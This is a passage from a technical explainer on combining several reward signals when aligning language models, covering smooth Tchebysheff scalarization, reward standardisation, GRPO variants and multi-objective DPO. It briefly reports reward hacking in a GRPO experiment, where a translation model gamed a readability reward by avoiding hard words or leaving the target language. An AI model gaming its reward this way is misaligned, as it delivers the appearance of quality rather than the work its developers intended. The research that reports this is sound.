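The first term and the ideal values are constants, so minimising this means maximising $\sum_i \lambda_i r_i$, the ordinary weighted sum. At $\mu = 10$, subtracting $10 \log 2$ from the scores in the table leaves 0.253 for A and B and 0.300 for C, close to their average weighted shortfalls of 0.25 and 0.30.

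The threshold depends on how far the compromise lies below the line between the extremes. Replacing C with other responses that score equally on both rewards gives:

| Rewards of the compromise | Selected when μ is below about |
|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.45) | 1.24 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.61 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.28 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.15 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.07 |

All five responses are Pareto-optimal when the policy must choose only one. As $\mu$ grows, the poorest compromises are the first that the smooth rule can no longer select. A developer who would never want a response that scores 0.1 on both rewards loses nothing by using a $\mu$ at which the rule can't select it.

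When there are finitely many responses, the error bound gives a quick way to find a safe value of $\mu$. If the weights give the desired response equal weighted shortfalls, it beats every response with different rewards by at least some gap $\delta > 0$ under the exact rule. Smoothing adds at most $\mu \log m$ to its score and never lowers another response's score below the exact value, so the desired response still wins if $\mu < \delta / \log m$. For C, the gap is 0.2, which guarantees success for $\mu$ below about 0.29. The true threshold is more than twice as high.

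These numbers all depend on the scale of the rewards. If both rewards and the ideal point were ten times as large, the threshold for C would be 6.1. They also depend on the weights. With more objectives, each weight is typically smaller, which shrinks the weighted shortfalls relative to $\mu$.

### Reaching a whole curved front

For continuous fronts, Lin and colleagues prove that there is a threshold $\mu^*$ such that, for any smaller $\mu$, every Pareto-optimal outcome is an optimum of the smooth rule for some weights. They make two assumptions about the front, which they describe as a surface $\phi(r) = 0$:

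- All the first derivatives of $\phi$ are positive, up to a change of sign. This rules out outcomes that are only weakly Pareto-optimal.
- All the second derivatives of $\phi$ are bounded, so the front has no sharp corners.

The level curves of the exact rule are right-angled corners, and smoothing rounds them. A rounded corner can still touch the bottom of a dent in the front, provided it bends more sharply than the dent. The corner's curvature grows in proportion to $1/\mu$, while the second assumption limits the curvature of the front, so the corner fits into the dent when $\mu$ is small enough.

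The proof compares the two surfaces only near the point where they touch, so a distant outcome could still score better. This can happen on the inward-bending front $r_2 = (1 - \sqrt{r_1})^2$, which violates both assumptions at its ends but not in the middle. With equal weights and the ideal point at (1, 1), the rounded corner fits at (0.25, 0.25) when $\mu$ is below 0.25, but the two ends of the front score better until $\mu$ falls below about 0.205.

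Between those two values, (0.25, 0.25) is only a local optimum. At $\mu = 0.22$, an optimiser that takes small gradient steps along the front from $r_1 = 0.3$ still converges to that point. The local threshold may therefore be more useful for gradient training, although the result depends on where training starts.

Lin and colleagues show that any $\mu$ is enough to reach the whole front if the front is convex in the sense that lets a weighted sum reach every point on it. Such a front bulges outward and curves away from the rounded corner, so the two can't cross, however rounded the corner is.

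These results concern the best outcome under the rule, which a neural network may not find. For gradient methods, Lin and colleagues prove that wherever the gradient of the smooth function is zero, the solution is *Pareto stationary*, meaning that some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. Pareto-optimal solutions to an unconstrained problem are Pareto stationary, but much worse solutions can be too. Lin and colleagues note that the exact rule and the adaptive gradient methods have the same limited guarantee. If all the objectives are convex and are to be minimized, the smooth function is also convex, and gradient descent can find its global minimum.

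### What the weights do after smoothing

Smoothing also changes which outcome a given set of weights selects. For the mixtures of A and B, with weight $\lambda$ on helpfulness and the ideal point at (1, 1), setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal probability of A:

$$p = \lambda + \mu \log \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lambda},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Under the exact rule, a weight of 0.7 gives A 70% of the time. With $\mu = 0.01$ it gives A 70.8% of the time, with $\mu = 0.1$ 78.5%, and with $\mu$ above about 0.35 always. A developer who wants 70% at $\mu = 0.1$ needs a weight of 0.642. Smoothing thus exaggerates any preference that isn't even, and a developer who reads the weights as exact ratios between shortfalls will be slightly wrong.

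Every mixture remains reachable at any $\mu$, and each weight has only one best mixture. Kubo and colleagues prove both facts for expected rewards in general when there are finitely many states and actions. The attainable set is then a convex polytope, whose corners violate Lin and colleagues' smoothness assumption. To prove uniqueness, Kubo and colleagues drop the logarithm, which doesn't change the optimum. The remaining sum of exponentials is strictly convex in the rewards, so it is minimized by a single reward vector in the attainable set. Several policies may share that reward vector.

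To reach a chosen Pareto-optimal point, they use the fact that a polytope has a supporting hyperplane with strictly positive coefficients $n_i$ there. The weights need to satisfy

$$\lambda_i \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_i (z_i - r_i)}{\mu}\right) = c\, n_i$$

for some constant $c$. The left side rises steadily with $\lambda_i$, so there is a solution for every $c$, and adjusting $c$ makes the weights add up to 1. The smooth rule's level surface then has the same slope as the hyperplane, which makes the chosen point optimal.

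Kubo and colleagues also prove that, if every weight stays above a fixed minimum, changing the weights moves the outcome by at most a constant multiple of that change. A weighted sum lacks this property because its outcome jumps from one corner of the polytope to the next. But the constant can be large. In the two-response example, $p$ changes at a rate of $1 + 4\mu$ near equal weights, so at $\mu = 10$ a change of 0.01 in the weight moves the mixture by 41 percentage points. The rule is still continuous, but its outcome is nearly as hard to control through the weights as that of a weighted sum. The proof's formula for the constant is too loose to indicate the actual sensitivity. At $\mu = 0.1$, with the ideal point at (1.1, 1.1) and weights of at least 0.1, the formula gives a factor of about 6.5 million, while the true factor is below 2.

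### The first experiments

Lin and colleagues first tested the smooth rule on networks that learn several tasks at once. Their main dataset was NYUv2, a collection of indoor photographs. The network has to label the objects in each image, estimate depth and predict the orientation of surfaces. They compared each method with three separate networks trained on one task each, and averaged the relative change across tasks:

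| Method | Average change |
|---|---|
| Exact Tchebysheff | −5.67% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | +0.88% |
| Smooth Tchebysheff, equal weights | +8.54% |
| DB-MTL (adaptive gradient method) | +8.91% |

The exact rule performed worse than adding up the losses, and smoothing it raised the average by 14 points. Results varied by task, though. Compared with the separate networks, the smooth rule cut the absolute depth error by about 26% and raised the main labelling score by 8%, but its mean error on surface orientation was 6% higher.

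On QM9, where a network predicts eleven properties of molecules, every joint method did far worse than separate networks. The smooth rule averaged −58.1% relative to them, the same as DB-MTL, which took about 4.6 times as long to run. Equal weights gave −146% and the exact rule −252%. Lin and colleagues also tried smoothed gradient descent ascent, which keeps the exact maximum but damps the oscillations, and it gave −219%. On Office-31, an image-classification dataset with three domains, the smooth rule had the best average at +1.48%.

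The weighted sum in these comparisons used equal weights. In experiments by Xin and colleagues, varying the weights traced the whole trade-off curve, which suggests that tuning them could have narrowed the difference. The results are therefore better evidence about smooth versus exact Tchebysheff than about the smooth rule versus a well-tuned weighted sum.

The second group of experiments tests coverage of the front more directly. Lin and colleagues trained a small network that takes the weights as input and outputs a solution, so that a single network represents the whole front. They measured how far its hypervolume fell short of the true front's on six synthetic problems and five from engineering design. The smooth rule came closest on 10 of the 11. The table gives four of them, in thousandths, where lower is better:

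| Problem | Weighted sum | Exact Tchebysheff | Smooth Tchebysheff |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2, cost front $c_2 = (1 - \sqrt{c_1})^2$ | 13.7 | 7.97 | 5.73 |
| F5, cost front $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$ | 172 | 6.86 | 5.99 |
| Rocket injector | 142 | 27.3 | 10.8 |
| Hatch cover | 7.89 | 10.1 | 7.97 |

F2 and F5 have the same two curves as the earlier examples, but their objectives are minimized, so F5 is now the difficult one for a weighted sum. On F5, the weighted sum's shortfall is almost 29 times that of the smooth rule, compared with 2.4 times on F2. Most of the improvement on F5 comes from the Tchebysheff rule rather than the smoothing, since the exact version does nearly as well. The smooth rule lost only on the hatch cover problem, by 1%.

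Lin and colleagues varied $\mu$ on the five engineering problems and found no single best value. Of the four they tried, 0.5 was best for the hatch cover and a truss, 0.1 for a disk brake and a gear train, and 0.01 for the rocket injector. At $\mu = 0.5$, the hatch cover's figure was 7.81, better than the weighted sum's. On the rocket injector, $\mu = 1$ gave 32.4, worse than no smoothing at all, and the best setting, 0.01, gave 19.5, still much worse than the 10.8 in the main comparison.

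One could also start with a large $\mu$ for stability and reduce it during training for accuracy. Lin and colleagues saw no clear improvement from this and kept $\mu$ fixed in all their experiments. They tuned it only lightly and leave choosing it automatically to future work.

### Smoothing in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, rewards arrive over several steps, but the Tchebysheff function applies to their totals, so the Bellman equation doesn't directly apply. Kubo and colleagues get around this with the moving weights. At each iteration, they compute $\lambda_i \alpha_i$ from the current policy's expected rewards and hold these weights fixed while improving the policy. The weighted sum of rewards adds up over steps, so the Bellman equation works again. A KL penalty keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Because this reference policy changes during training, the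 penalty doesn't shift the final optimum, whereas a penalty toward a fixed reference would. In the finite case, they prove that the gap to the best score shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ iterations.

A neural-network version had the best average hypervolume rank of six methods, 1.75, in tests on eight discrete-action control tasks with eight random seeds. A simpler version, which kept the smooth rule but dropped the penalty for moving away from the previous policy, averaged 3.00, and a weighted sum in the same codebase averaged 4.25. This suggests that the scalarization and the penalty each contribute. The full method's advantage over the weighted sum was much smaller on expected utility, where their average ranks were 3.12 and 3.88 and the confidence intervals overlapped.

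Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) adapt $\mu$ during training in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. They argue that a fixed value is hard to choose in reinforcement learning because the scale of the learning signal changes as the policy improves. Their method, PASTA, lowers $\mu$ steadily throughout training. If the gradients of two objectives point in opposing directions in more than 40% of sampled pairs, it raises $\mu$ until the conflict subsides. It also guarantees each objective a minimum share so that none is ignored.

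The main task was a ground robot that searches for objects while limiting its exposure and exploring the area. Murillo-González and colleagues trained every method with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for eight sets of weights and five random seeds:

| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Exact Tchebysheff | 0.122 |
| Smooth, μ = 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Smooth, μ = 1 | 0.187 |
| Smooth, μ = 10 | 0.200 |
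| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| PASTA | 0.291 |

Among the fixed settings, more smoothing gave better results all the way up to $\mu = 10$, where the rule is practically a weighted sum. So on this task, the smooth rule on its own did no better than a weighted sum of the rewards.

PASTA did much better, but its ablations don't show that adaptive smoothing caused the gain. The full system also includes PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each objective's gradient, and a separate value estimate for each objective. With everything else in place, a fixed $\mu$ of 5 reached a hypervolume of 0.290, and lowering $\mu$ on a schedule that ignored gradient conflict reached 0.295. Removing PCGrad reduced the hypervolume to 0.187. Murillo-González and colleagues argue that adaptation makes the results more dependable, because the fixed value of 5 was the worst choice for some sets of weights. They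 may be right, but the average hypervolumes for the different ways of setting $\mu$ differ by much less than their standard deviations of about 0.025.

The way PASTA uses the smooth rule may explain why $\mu$ mattered so little. In the update that Murillo-González and colleagues give, the policy step adds the objectives' gradients without weighting them, so the shares affect only the training of the value estimates. Their formula for the shares also omits the factor $\lambda_i$, so the shares approach equality as $\mu$ grows, whatever weights the user has chosen.

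Fronts with gaps are a harder test, and Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) include them in their benchmark, *GraphAllocBench*. An agent divides a city's resources among competing demands, using a single policy that has to respond to any set of weights. They trained a PPO agent with the smooth rule and evaluated it deterministically, so it couldn't fill a gap by mixing outcomes at random. It was the most robust of four algorithms on the hardest problems with sparse rewards and non-convex fronts, although a competitor, PSL, had the highest hypervolume on most problems. The main comparison doesn't include the same agent trained with a weighted sum.

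The agent still did poorly on fronts that were both non-convex and discontinuous. In one problem, an objective gives no reward until the agent has produced more than five units. The agent often produced a few units and stopped, which used up resources without earning any reward. The smooth rule gives this neglected objective a large weight in the gradient, but the reward is flat below the threshold, so the weight multiplies a gradient of zero whatever the value of $\mu$.

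A second difficulty is that the best outcome on such a front jumps as the weights change, while a policy network tends to respond smoothly to its input. Kubo and colleagues' proof of continuity requires a convex attainable set, which a deterministic policy choosing among separate allocations doesn't have. GraphAllocBench accordingly reports more variable results and poorer approximations of the front on its problems with sudden changes in reward than on a smooth problem with the same structure.

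## Why must rewards be standardised before they are compared?

The Tchebysheff rule looks for the largest weighted shortfall, which makes sense only if the shortfalls are in comparable units. Suppose the harmlessness reward in the lock example ran from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, and the ideal point moved to (1, 100) to match. With equal weights:

| Response | Rewards | Weighted shortfalls | Largest |
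|---|---|---|---|
| A (full instructions) | (1, 0) | 0 and 50 | 50 |
| B (refusal) | (0, 100) | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |
| C (general remarks) | (0.4, 40) | 0.3 and 30 | 30 |

The rule now selects B, the refusal, although the responses have not changed. C wins only if the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.984 and 0.994, a range few developers would think to search. Dividing the harmlessness scores by 100 makes the rule select C again at equal weights. The weighted sum is just as sensitive to scale. Without this division, B scores 50, C 20.2 and A 0.5 at equal weights.

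Rewards used in practice also differ in scale, though by less than this. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into Chinese using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In three kinds of text, the standard deviation of the readability scores was 11 to 24 times that of the accuracy scores.

### An arbitrary constant for every prompt

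Dividing by a fixed number isn't always enough, because the level of a learned reward is arbitrary too. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so adding a constant $C(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$ doesn't change how well the reward model fits the labels, and this constant can differ between prompts. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any non-linear transformation of the reward is sensitive to this constant.

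The weighted sum is linear, so the constants cancel when training compares two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt:

$$\sum_i w_i \left[\big(r_i(x,y) + C_i(x)\big) - \big(r_i(x,y') + C_i(x)\big)\right] = \sum_i w_i \left[r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y')\right].$$

Under the Tchebysheff rule, the shortfall becomes $z_i - r_i(x,y) - C_i(x)$, and the constant $C_i(x)$ can change which shortfall is largest. The table uses the original lock scores with equal weights and an ideal point of (2, 2), which is higher than every score in the table.

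| Added to every harmlessness score | Largest for A | Largest for B | Largest for C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | C |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.05 | B |

All three rows fit the same preference labels equally well, yet each leads to a different answer.

The problem is milder if the developer applies the rule to expected rewards over all prompts, because then only the average of the constants matters, and an ideal point estimated from the same reward model shifts by the same amount. If the developer applies the rule to each response, which is necessary for C to beat a mixture of A and B, the ideal point must shift with each prompt's constant.

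Wang, Nagpal and colleagues faced the same difficulty with a different non-linear rule. They call a response good on a given reward if a labeller would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt, and they replace each reward with

$$u_i(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

the log of the probability that the labeller would. Subtracting the reference response's score removes the constant. If the judgements on different rewards are independent given the prompt and response, adding up the $u_i$ gives the log of the probability that the response is good on all of them.

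Like the Tchebysheff rule, the transformed sum favours balanced responses. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both rewards, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw rewards add up to the same total for each response. But the first has a 0.81 probability of being good on both rewards and the second about 0.45, so the transformed sum is higher for the first.

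In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed sum did better than a weighted sum of raw rewards, even when the weighted sum used the best of nine weights. Performance was measured by the share of responses that beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which favours the balance that the transformation aims for. An ablation on helpfulness alone is more informative about the level problem. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected if constants cancel. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues attribute this to the arbitrary constants, but add that zero may just have been too high or too low.

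### Four ways to normalise a reward

Developers have several ways to put rewards on a common footing:

- The *z-score* subtracts the mean $m$ of the observed rewards and divides by their standard deviation $s$, giving $(r - m)/s$.
- *Min–max scaling* maps the observed range onto the interval from 0 to 1, giving $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$.
- The *quantile* replaces a reward with the share of observed rewards that are no higher.
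- *Reference-model normalisation*, which Wang and colleagues use in MPO and take from earlier work on DPO, subtracts a quantity that depends on the reference model's responses:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y')}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The first three can use statistics from the whole dataset or only from responses to the same prompt. The last always works prompt by prompt.

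They react differently to outliers. For example, five responses might have rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 before the top reward rises to 24. The table gives the gap between the responses that score 0 and 3, whose rewards haven't changed.

| Method | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| z-score | 2.12 | 0.33 |
| Min–max | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Quantile | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reference-model | 3 | 3 |

One extreme score shrinks every ordinary difference on that reward by a factor of about six, so the other reward has more influence on the result. Quantiles avoid this, but they ignore how much better the top response is. A policy that gives the responses scoring 0 and 24 half the time each averages a reward of 12, while one that always gives the response scoring 3 averages 3. Their average quantiles are 0.6 and 0.8, so the order reverses. Quantiles can therefore change which policies are Pareto-optimal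 on average. Z-scores and min–max scaling with dataset-wide statistics only stretch and shift the axes, so the Pareto-optimal policies stay the same.

Skewed rewards make it hard to choose an ideal point for z-scores. Suppose 95% of responses pass a check for insults and 5% solve a hard problem, and each reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The best possible z-score is 0.23 on the first reward and 4.36 on the second. An ideal value of 3 for both would be far above the best score on the first and below the best score on the second. With min–max scaling, the best observed value is always 1, so Murillo-González and colleagues scale rewards by their running ranges and fix the ideal point slightly above 1. Quantiles also have a maximum of 1, but a failure has a quantile of 0.05 on the insult check and 0.95 on the hard problem, so failing to solve the problem barely counts as a shortfall.

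### Dataset statistics or prompt statistics

Standardising with dataset-wide statistics does not remove the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards, and these constants can also distort the scale. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and the constants vary independently across prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the overall standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. The meaningless variation in the constants then causes z-scores to shrink real differences between responses to less than half their size.

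Standardising with statistics from a single prompt removes the constants but can amplify noise. If a prompt has two responses with rewards of 0.500 and 0.501, min–max scaling turns these into 0 and 1, the largest difference the scale allows. *RAGEN-2* (2026) analyses the equivalent problem with z-scores and proves that a lower bound on the error in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. When all the rewards are identical, *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks sets of items, gives every candidate the same small value, so the objective does not favour any of them.

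Standardising rewards with per-prompt statistics also removes information about absolute quality. If every sampled response to a prompt is dangerous, the least dangerous one still gets the highest score. This loses little when the reward model was trained only on comparisons within prompts, because those labels never set an absolute level. The loss matters more when zero has a meaning, as it does when the reward is the number of tests a program passes.

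Reference-model normalisation solves the level problem by subtracting a quantity from each reward, without division. Adding a constant to every response's reward changes this quantity by the same amount, so the constant cancels. When $\beta$ is very large, the quantity is the average reward under the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it becomes the highest reward that any response to the prompt can get, and the normalised reward becomes the negative of the response's shortfall from that maximum. In this limit, maximising the lowest normalised reward is the Tchebysheff rule with equal weights and a separate ideal point for each prompt.

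The lock example is already close to that limit at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, the normalised rewards are about (0.11, −0.89), (−0.89, 0.11) and (−0.49, −0.49), so C has the highest minimum. A developer who has trained an optimal policy $\pi_i$ for each reward doesn't need to estimate the expectation, because the normalised reward equals $\beta \log (\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

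This normalisation gives the rewards a shared level but not a shared spread, although Wang and colleagues describe it as putting them on a shared scale. If the harmlessness scores run from 0 to 100, the lowest normalised rewards are about −99.9 for A, −0.89 for B and −59.9 for C, and the refusal wins again. A developer using max-min alignment would still need to rescale rewards with very different spreads first.

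The choice of standardisation method may not matter much, as long as it puts the rewards on a roughly common scale. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared min–max scaling with a smooth approximation to ranking within a batch. On two pairs of rewards from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, the two methods produced close fronts over five random seeds. Making the ranking approximation sharper or flatter also had little effect on three pairs of rewards. An advantage of the ranking approximation is that the developer doesn't need to know each reward's range in advance.

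### Standardising before or after adding

The clearest experiments on scale in language-model training use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and judges each one against the rest of the group. With several rewards, the usual version adds them first and then standardises the total. Ichihara and colleagues standardise each reward and then add:

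$$A_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i - \text{mean}\left(\sum_i r_i\right)}{\text{std}\left(\sum_i r_i\right)}, \qquad A_{\text{MO-GRPO}} = \sum_i \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}.$$

The *advantage* determines how strongly training encourages or discourages a response. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, for large groups of responses and uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first reward. Standardising the rewards first makes both correlations about 0.71.

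They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with BLEURT as the reward for accuracy and jReadability for ease of reading. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of the original model, considering both qualities. The results for Llama 3.2 3B were:

| Method | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
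| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO (no division by the standard deviation) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model raised its readability score partly by avoiding difficult Japanese words, to the point that some outputs contained no Japanese. Similarly, when the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO.

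Much of this failure came from a readability reward that was easy to exploit. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the GRPO figure fell to 1.2%, and MO-GRPO's lead in win rate shrank, with 74.0% against GRPO's 71.5%. Even without such a penalty, the larger Qwen 2.5 7B didn't sacrifice accuracy for readability under GRPO in the Japanese task.

In another ablation, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and variance once, on older translation data, and kept them fixed. The model no longer exploited the readability reward, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. The researchers conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group.

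Giving standardised rewards equal weight can also leave a model almost unchanged when the rewards conflict. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a quality reward that favours long answers with one for staying near a target length. MO-GRPO moved Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. They consider staying near the original model optimal when the objectives conflict, but the result could equally mean that the method found nothing to improve. If two rewards are perfectly anti-correlated, their z-scores cancel exactly and the advantage is zero for every response.

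*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) also standardises each reward within its group before adding, then standardises the total across the batch. It does this to avoid losing information as well as to correct for differences in scale. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass/fail rewards. If the first response fails both and the second passes one, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second instead passes both, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation of the total removes the difference. Standardising each reward first gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second response passes both.

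One experiment trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation formatted 0% of responses correctly. One possible reason is that the division enlarges the small difference that formatting makes when all the responses in a group are equally correct. This amplification may therefore be useful on some prompts, even though it adds noise on others.

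*Two is better than one* (2026) found a similar advantage in standardising each reward before adding them together when training a model of the same size on mathematics with two reward signals. Accuracy stayed at its peak, whereas it peaked early and then slowly declined when the rewards were added first.

All these GRPO experiments add the standardised rewards, so they show why scale matters for a weighted sum. They don't test the Tchebysheff rule, which is sensitive to the rewards' levels as well as their scales.

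### Exchange rates set by the dataset

Standardising may look like a technical step, but it decides how much of one reward is worth giving up for another. With z-scores, the weighted sum is

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{s_i}\, r_i + \text{constant},$$

so halving a reward's spread in the dataset doubles its effective weight. The Tchebysheff rule has the same dependence, with $\lambda_i/s_i$ in place of $\lambda_i$. Bhatnagar and colleagues standardise rewards by their observed distributions, so the question arises for their method too.

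Ichihara and colleagues' figures for Llama's Chinese translations show how much the exchange rate between accuracy and readability can vary. With equal weights on the z-scores, a gain of 0.01 in BLEURT offsets a loss of about 0.11 readability points on social-media text and 0.24 on speech. Accuracy therefore counts about twice as much in speech, although nobody decided that it should.

Standardisation can make the selected response less safe when harmful examples are added to the dataset, because a larger standard deviation makes each unit of harm count for less. In the lock example, suppose both rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 in the dataset. Equal weights on the standardised shortfalls select C. A developer worried about misuse then adds many dangerous responses, and the standard deviation of harmlessness rises to 0.8. The largest weighted shortfalls become 0.625 for A, 1.25 for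 B and 0.75 for C, so the rule now selects A, the full instructions.

When the statistics come from a single prompt, one extra response can change how the others rank. If full instructions and a refusal are the only two responses in a group, their summed z-scores tie. If the model also samples a response that scores (0.5, −2), the spread of harmlessness scores grows, and the full instructions then have a higher sum than the refusal.

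Using raw rewards doesn't avoid the judgement, because their scales also set an exchange rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that raw reward-model scores have no inherent meaning and that only their order is trustworthy. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores measures how reliably labellers agree, not how much the difference matters. If labellers agree 99% of the time about which response is more polite and 73% of the time about which is safer, the gaps are about 4.6 and 1. Adding the raw rewards would give politeness more influence than safety simply because it is easier to judge.

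Standardising at least makes the result independent of each reward model's units, and the developer can use the weights to adjust how much each reward counts relative to the others. Ichihara and colleagues consider equal weights reasonable for objectives that are meant to be equally important, but problematic for safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. A reward model's scores can have a small spread because the model barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Dividing by the spread then mostly magnifies the model's errors.

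Weights don't always produce the intended priorities, even when each reward is standardised separately. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers to competition problems exceeded the limit. The length reward was so much easier to earn that the model maximised it first. When the researchers gave the length reward only to correct answers, the weights had a more predictable effect.

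To keep new data from silently changing the trade-off between rewards, a developer can compute the standardisation statistics once on a chosen dataset and keep them fixed. Those statistics may not suit other material, however, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable across different kinds of text. A developer can also measure rewards relative to responses whose quality people can judge directly, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did when they used a stock refusal as the reference for harmlessness. Choosing the reference is still a value judgement. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues note that the reference acts much like a weight, since lowering it makes a reward easier to satisfy and shifts training toward the other rewards.

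## How is smooth Tchebysheff scalarization built into direct preference optimisation?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a formula for the best policy under a single reward, so a developer with several rewards must choose what to scalarize. They can combine each response's rewards into one score before training, or combine whole training objectives, each with its own average reward and KL penalty. In the lock example, the smooth Tchebysheff rule with equal weights produces the compromise C (general remarks about locks) about 65% of the time when applied to each response's rewards, but only about 16% of the time when applied to the objectives.

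### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, and Zhou and colleagues set out its derivation before extending it to several rewards. For one prompt $x$, the aim is to maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Consider the policy that multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward:

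$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

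Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi_r$ is the unique best policy.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. DPO avoids the sum by using the formula for the reward in reverse. It treats the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, as the optimum for some unknown reward, and adjusts the policy until that implied reward fits the labels. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

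$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(h)\right], \qquad h = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Training starts from the reference model, where $h = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$ on every pair. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to $\sigma(-h)$, the probability that the implied reward gives to the wrong order. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little influence.

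When $\beta$ is small, a modest majority among labellers leads to a large change in the model's odds. Suppose labellers prefer full instructions (A) to a refusal (B) 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of A against B by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

### Adding a weighted sum to DPO

Zhou and colleagues' method, MODPO, trains on the weighted sum. The formula for the reward holds for any reward, so they apply it to the combined one, with $\pi_w$ as the best policy for weights $w$:

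$$\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The labels, however, usually concern one quality at a time. A labeller marks which response is more helpful, or which is less harmful, and nobody marks which has the higher weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues therefore choose one objective $k$ that has preference pairs, solve the equation for $r_k$, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model for those pairs. $Z(x)$ cancels again. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

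$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\, \Delta - \frac{1}{w_k} \sum_{i \neq k} w_i \left[r_i(x,y_w) - r_i(x,y_l)\right]\right)\right].$$

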